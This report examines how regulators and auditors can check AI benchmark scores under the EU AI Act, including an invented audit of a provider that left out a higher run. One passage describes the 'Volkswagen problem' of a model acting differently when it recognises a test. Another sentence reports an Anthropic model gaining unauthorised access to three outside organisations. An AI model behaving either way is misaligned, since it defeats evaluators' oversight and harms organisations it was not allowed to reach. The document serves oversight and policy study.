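An auditor's contract with the developer affects what the auditor can find. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually negotiate access case by case, and can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. The AI Evaluator Forum recommends baseline terms for such agreements. Its first standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and rules out payment that depends on the result. For an audit of a benchmark score, the contract should also let the auditor see every run and choose which ones to repeat.

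### Evaluators inside the company

An audit that starts after the provider has reported its score depends on the records the provider kept. An embedded evaluator would instead work inside the company while staff train and test the model, and could see every run as it happened. This would make it much harder for the provider to test a model ten times and submit only the lowest score.

The European AI Office has organised a workshop on embedded evaluations of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and its form includes questions about participants' experience with risk evaluations. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for legislation that would place evaluators inside the leading AI companies.

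One objection to an audit is its cost. If a small team for each company cost $1 million a year, covering 15 providers would cost $15 million a year, which is little compared with what these companies spend on computing. Qualified people may be harder to find than the money. The UK AISI reports that government evaluators are still debating which measures to prioritise with limited finances, staff and time.

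Companies also worry that an evaluator who can see model weights, training methods and security plans could leak them or become a target for spies. Export controls may also stop foreign nationals from seeing some of this material, which could be a problem for a European evaluator at an American company.

Brundage and colleagues suggest monitored devices, work on company premises, and secure computing environments that protect the company's model from the evaluator and the evaluator's questions from the company. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such an environment, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use. Secure environments are a promising answer to the secrecy objection, but they haven't yet been proven for the largest models.

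The third objection is capture. Evaluators who spend months working beside a company's staff may come to share the staff's assumptions. They may also avoid a harsh finding if they depend on the company's goodwill for access or hope to work there later. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce this risk, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works. The rules on independence and payment would matter more for embedded evaluators than for outside ones.

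### An invented audit

In this invented case, a law places extra duties on any model that scores at least 80% on the 200-question science test. The rules require testing with the same limit on answer length that customers get, and a correct answer counts with or without its letter. A provider called Arden reports a score of 79%, or 158 correct answers.

The auditor first requests the model version, settings, scoring code and logs of every run. From these, the auditor finds that Arden ran the test twice. In the earlier run, which staff had labelled "debugging", the model got 163 questions right, or 81.5%, but Arden didn't report that result.

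Two scientists then check all 200 answers and find one mistake in the key. Arden's model had answered that question correctly, so correcting the key would raise its score by half a point. The auditor tells the regulator about the mistake but continues to use the official key, because changing the test for one provider would make its score harder to compare with other providers' scores.

Next, the auditor reads the 42 answers that the program marked wrong in the reported run. Two are correct but don't give the letter. Accepting them, as the rules require, brings the total to 160, or exactly 80%. Six others stop mid-sentence because Arden limited answers to 4,000 tokens, while its customers can get 32,000.

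The auditor checks that the model is the version on sale, then runs the test five times with the customers' limit and a corrected scoring program. The model gets 163, 165, 161, 166 and 165 questions right, an average of 164, or 82%. It now averages four correct on the six questions where its answers had been cut off. Those four and the two scoring mistakes account for the whole difference between 158 and 164.

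The auditor then calculates the error in two ways:

- The five totals have a standard deviation of two questions, or 1 percentage point. The standard error of their average is 1/√5, or about 0.45 points. With only five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the model's expected score on these 200 questions is 80.8% to 83.2%.
- If the questions are a random sample of similar ones, the standard error is about 2.6 points. The interval for the model's accuracy on all such questions is then about 77% to 87%.

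The auditor checks for contamination by writing 100 new questions of similar difficulty. The model gets 79% of them right, 3 points less than on the official test. The standard error of that difference is about 5 points, so there is no good evidence of contamination. But a small amount could still have raised the model's score above the threshold.

Before finishing the report, the auditor lets Arden correct factual errors. Arden says that an employee copied the 4,000-token limit from an older test by mistake. The auditor can't tell whether this is true and makes no finding about intent.

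In the final opinion, the auditor treats the benchmark as usable, with one known mistake, but rejects the reported run because its answer limit and scoring broke the rules. The auditor also rejects Arden's claim to be below the threshold and criticises the company for leaving out the earlier run. With query access alone, the auditor would still have measured 82% but would not have learned about that run.

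The legal result depends on how the legislator defined the threshold. If the threshold is a pass mark on these 200 questions, Arden's model is above it. If it refers to wider scientific ability, the auditor can't rule out a true value below 80%, and the regulator would need more evidence. Under Hobbhahn and colleagues' rule, Arden could also argue that its own score should stand because a 3-point difference isn't "substantial".

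### What would a clean result have established?

If the auditor had found no faults and the five reruns had averaged 79%, the regulator would have good evidence that Arden had reported its score honestly. It still wouldn't know whether the model's wider accuracy was below 80%, because the margin of error around 79% extends above 80%.

A clean audit also can't show that a model lacks an ability. The auditor can test only the prompts, tools and settings available at the time, and a customer may later find a better combination, as OpenAI did for its own model on ARC-AGI-3.

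Deliberate deception is harder still to rule out. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) describe the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel engines had software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI model may likewise behave differently when it recognises a test, whether or not its developer intended this. The International Network advises evaluators to report any sign of such awareness in a model's replies, but warns that a lack of signs doesn't prove the model was unaware. Only the highest of AVERI's four levels is meant to withstand determined deception, and Brundage and colleagues considered it infeasible in January 2026.

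The legislator, not the auditor, has to justify using these science questions and setting the threshold at 80%. The auditor can't vouch for other models Arden uses internally unless the audit covers them.

The result can also become outdated quickly. Arden could release an update the following week that answers five more questions correctly, raising the model's score to 81.5%. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that each opinion specify the model version and safety settings it covers, and that it expire when these change significantly. Neither auditors nor regulators have agreed on how large a change must be to require a new audit.

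## Who answers for the choice of benchmark and for a wrong result?

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission is responsible for choosing any official benchmark and threshold, and the provider is responsible for the accuracy of what it reports. The Act places no duties on benchmark developers. A provider can challenge its model's classification in court, but nobody has an equally direct way to challenge a wrongful exemption.

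| Decision | Who is responsible | What they must explain | How others can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an official benchmark and threshold | Commission, by delegated act | Reasons for the act | Parliament or Council can block it, and the EU courts can annul it |
| Reporting a score | Provider | Its methods and evidence | The Commission can ask questions, rerun the test and impose a fine |
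| Testing a model for the regulator | Commission, or experts it appoints | Purpose of the access request and reasons for it | The provider can object to an expert |
| Classifying a model | Commission | Reasons for the decision | EU courts, or a reassessment if the Commission designated the model |
| Imposing a fine | Commission | Preliminary findings | Written reply, access to the file, then the EU courts |

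### Challenging the choice of benchmark

The European Parliament and the Council each have three months to block a delegated act under Article 51(3), and can extend that period by another three. The EU treaties require the Commission to give reasons for the act. A provider directly affected by the act can usually ask the EU courts to annul it, but has only about two months to do so. After that, the provider can still argue that the benchmark rule is unlawful when it challenges a decision applying the rule to its own model.

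The judges normally leave the Commission some discretion on complex technical questions, so they wouldn't pick a better benchmark themselves. But in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether it supports the conclusion. A provider would therefore have a better chance arguing that a two-point difference is within the margin of error than that another test would have been fairer.

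For now there is no official benchmark to challenge, so the Commission has to justify only its decision to accept or reject a provider's evidence.

### Do benchmark authors have legal duties?

The AI Act regulates model providers, not benchmark authors. They don't have to correct errors they find in their benchmarks, report them to the AI Office or keep the scoring program working. HumanEval's licence provides the test "as is" and disclaims liability. Benchmark authors can take on duties by contract or by becoming one of the Commission's appointed experts.

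This seems fair to academics, who usually write benchmarks for research and might stop publishing them if they could be sued over a regulator's decision. It is more awkward when a benchmark's author is also a provider. OpenAI created or helped create three of the six benchmarks in Hobbhahn and colleagues' basket (HumanEval, SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench). There is no sign that it designed them with a legal threshold in mind, but a regulator that adopted them would be wise to keep its own fixed copy of each and take responsibility for correcting it.

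Auditors may face more legal risk. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, part of a 2024 report by the US agency, points out that financial auditors can be liable for false assurance. One commenter told the agency that if AI auditors could also be liable, their audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. An auditor can safely answer whether a provider ran a particular version of a test with the required settings, but few would want to guarantee that a model poses no systemic risk.

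### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's main powers are to request documents and information (Article 91), evaluate models (Article 92), order measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the fines also cover misleading answers and refusals to give access. A provider that sent the Commission a false benchmark score could therefore be fined even if its model was below the threshold.

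Before ordering measures under Article 93, the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue with the provider. The provider can offer commitments, such as repeating an evaluation with better tools, and the Commission can make them binding.

Under the European Commission's *Article 92* text, a request for model access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, as well as the fines for refusing. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, access can include the model's weights, its source code and the servers that run it, up to everything the provider's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging during the evaluation, which would help keep test questions secret.

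If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify them. The provider can object to an expert, but this is grounds for ending the appointment only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the legal criteria.

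Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages. The Commission must impose the fine within five years of the conduct, but each investigative step restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years. In an emergency, it can act before opening these proceedings, and even keep a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider broke the law.

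The provider can then go to court. Under the European Commission's *Article 101* text, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so an appeal carries some risk.

These rules apply to models. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission has drafted separate rules for certain AI systems, such as those built into very large online platforms, and planned to adopt them by the end of 2026.

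### How has it used these powers?

The Commission has mostly asked questions so far. Cornelißen reports that its first formal requests, in August 2026, went to more than 30 providers. The questions covered safety, security, copyright and transparency. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the Commission's first use of its powers but didn't name the companies.

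The requests went mainly to companies that weren't already in informal contact with the AI Office. In mid-September the Commission still hadn't said whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. A month later, Euronews reported that both had, after the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). The requests followed the Hugging Face hack and another incident that summer, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

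Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. One possible difficulty is the Act's exception for models still in research and development.

By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. It is unclear whether the Commission has used its own power under Article 92 to demand access to a model. A spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases", but as of early December there is no public record of a recall, an order under Article 93 or a fine.

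Some politicians want the AI Office to be more active. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

None of the publicly described requests concerns a disputed benchmark score. Nobody has yet seen how the Commission would defend one, or how much evidence the courts would expect.

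### Who can challenge a wrongful exemption?

If the Commission rejects a provider's arguments against classification, the provider can challenge that decision in court. The Commission may never issue a decision about a model that stays below the threshold, in which case a court has nothing to annul.

People who think a model is wrongly exempt can complain. Mätzler and 高 report that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool for the public, a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers. If a complaint from one of those companies leads to proceedings that could end in a fine, the Commission must hear the company that complained before closing them. The implementing regulation gives members of the public no similar right. An alert from the scientific panel is probably a stronger route, because the Act names it as a basis for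 designation.

The Commission's fines don't go to victims. The EU abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025, as Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note in *Catastrophic Liability*. For compensation, victims would have to rely on national law, including national versions of the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. That directive covers software and is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

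Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary safety standards can matter in a US negligence case, because courts ask what a reasonable company would have done. In a 1932 case, a court found that a tugboat's owner had breached the duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, even though tugboats commonly went without one. The court weighed the cost of a radio against the value of the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a developer that relied on one outdated benchmark might be negligent even if its competitors did the same, especially if a better test was cheap.

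### Responsibility inside the company

The Code of Practice asks providers to decide who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published in October, analyses this commitment, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a detailed checklist. It concentrates on the Code's four risk responsibilities, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. For a benchmark result, they might work like this:

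- **Ownership:** the head of research makes sure that the team uses the right model version and settings, and reports every run.
- **Support and monitoring:** a risk officer who isn't in charge of product launches helps the team and checks its work along the way.
- **Assurance:** internal auditors or an outside firm check whether the process worked, for example by looking for unreported runs.
- **Oversight:** a board committee reviews the results and asks why a model scored just below a threshold.

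In the invented audit, Arden's staff labelled a run "debugging" and the company left it out of its report. With these roles in place, the head of research would have to explain the omission, and the internal auditors would have to explain why they missed it. But Arden would still have to pay any fine, because the Act's duties apply to the provider.

The people given these roles need the means to do the work, so the Code also calls for companies to provide staff, money, information and computing power. An internal auditor with no computing budget, for example, can't rerun a test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a set of criteria for judging companies' safety plans, similarly includes a risk officer with sufficient resources, an internal audit function and a board committee. It also covers whether the company lets outside evaluators write their reports independently.

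Following the Code doesn't guarantee that a provider has met its legal duties. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that only official harmonised standards create a legal presumption of compliance, and there are none yet for these models. But the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

### Secret questions are harder to contest

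Hidden test questions make cheating harder, but they also make it harder for a provider to find mistakes. Suppose the Commission tells Arden that its model scored 82% on 200 secret questions, above the 80% threshold. Arden can't check whether the questions were relevant, whether the answers were right or whether its model's training data included similar questions.

Finding mistakes in the answer key may not help Arden much, because they often cause right answers to be marked wrong. Correcting those would raise its score and strengthen the case against it. Arden would do better to look for wrong answers that the scoring program accepted. It would need five to bring its total from 164 to 159, just below the threshold.

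Errors in scoring the reference model could matter even more. If the threshold is the 80% that another company's model scored, and the program wrongly rejected five of that model's answers, the correct threshold is 82.5% and Arden's model falls below it. Arden would need to see a competitor's test results to discover this.

The July regulation offers a possible compromise. After the Commission issues preliminary findings in a case that could lead to a fine, a few outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full documents on the provider's behalf, but can't share the contents with the provider. Arden's outside experts could check the secret questions and the competitor's answers without revealing either to Arden.

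But those rules cover fines, not classification decisions, and they exclude the Commission's internal documents. The Commission might argue that a secret question bank is an internal document, although it can disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement. The Charter of Fundamental Rights also gives people a general right to see their file, subject to legitimate confidentiality. A law that used secret tests should state that a provider's outside experts can inspect them before a classification becomes final.

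Another option is to publish the questions after using them once. Anyone could then check the result, but replacing the questions would be expensive. If 15 providers each submitted two models a year and every model needed 200 new questions, the Commission would need 6,000 questions a year. At an assumed €300 each, they would cost €1.8 million. Testing several models with the same questions before publishing them would reduce the cost.

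### Who pays for the test?

Good tests are expensive, and the companies with the most money to fund them often make the models being tested. For example, OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems built by Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, far above earlier models. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding.

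Epoch AI said its contract had kept it from disclosing the funding sooner and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for transparency. It also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that a held-out set would allow independent checks. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed OpenAI's score was legitimate but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before running its own evaluation.

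In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 and got about 10%. The score isn't evidence of cheating, since the released model, the amount of computing and the set of problems all differed. But if the benchmark had been a legal test, the company being tested would have had most of the answers, and a verbal promise would have been the main protection. A regulator could instead collect a fee from every provider and commission the tests itself, so no provider would own the questions.

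### Evaluators also depend on access

An evaluator that takes no money from a company may still need its cooperation. OpenAI asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. By early October OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all members of its safety staff. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's response.

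*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports the accounts of three dismissed employees. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, and replies that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email, but that the company had given her that access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked. In a joint letter, the three deny leaking concerns to the press and worry that OpenAI will use their dismissal to justify ending METR's work or restricting outside auditors.

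OpenAI says an investigation found that the researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

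Companies need to protect confidential information, and an employee who works with an evaluator can still break the rules. But if staff think they could lose their jobs for speaking openly to an evaluator, the evaluator will learn less, whatever the real reason for these dismissals. A written agreement on what staff may share, with a contact at the regulator for disputes, would protect both sides better than a judgement made afterwards.

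To address part of this problem, the AI Office has proposed scoring the outside evaluators hired by providers. The scores would cover evaluators' qualifications and their independence from the provider's management, money and operations. Experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal at a workshop in July and responded positively, though some raised concerns, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Commission notes that the criteria aren't meant for the scientific panel or for experts the Commission appoints itself.

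A score for independence won't help if the provider can suppress the findings. The AI Office's next workshop, planned for January 2027, will therefore consider when a provider may redact or delay a report by evaluators working inside the company. The European Commission's *Call for participants* also suggests discussing whether a report should disclose what access the provider refused, and whether evaluators should have to wait before taking certain jobs.

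### The US government's unpublished tests

The United States has given even less information about how it judges models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

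The framework's voluntary status, purpose and 30-day period are public. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without that information, outsiders can't check which tests the government uses, what result would cause concern or whether it treats every company alike.

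The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. Developers could train their models on published questions, and a detailed test of hacking or weapons knowledge might help an attacker. Developers might also be less willing to share unreleased models if the results could become public. But these reasons apply mainly to the questions and detailed results. The government could still publish the risks it tests for, the testing conditions, the criteria for asking a developer to delay a release, and the name of the official who decides.

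The EU doesn't require the Commission to publish its test questions either. The EU's advantage is that the Commission must give a provider reasons for a request, and the provider can challenge a decision in court. An American company that gets an informal request to delay a model may have no formal decision to challenge, and after June it has reason to fear export controls if it refuses.
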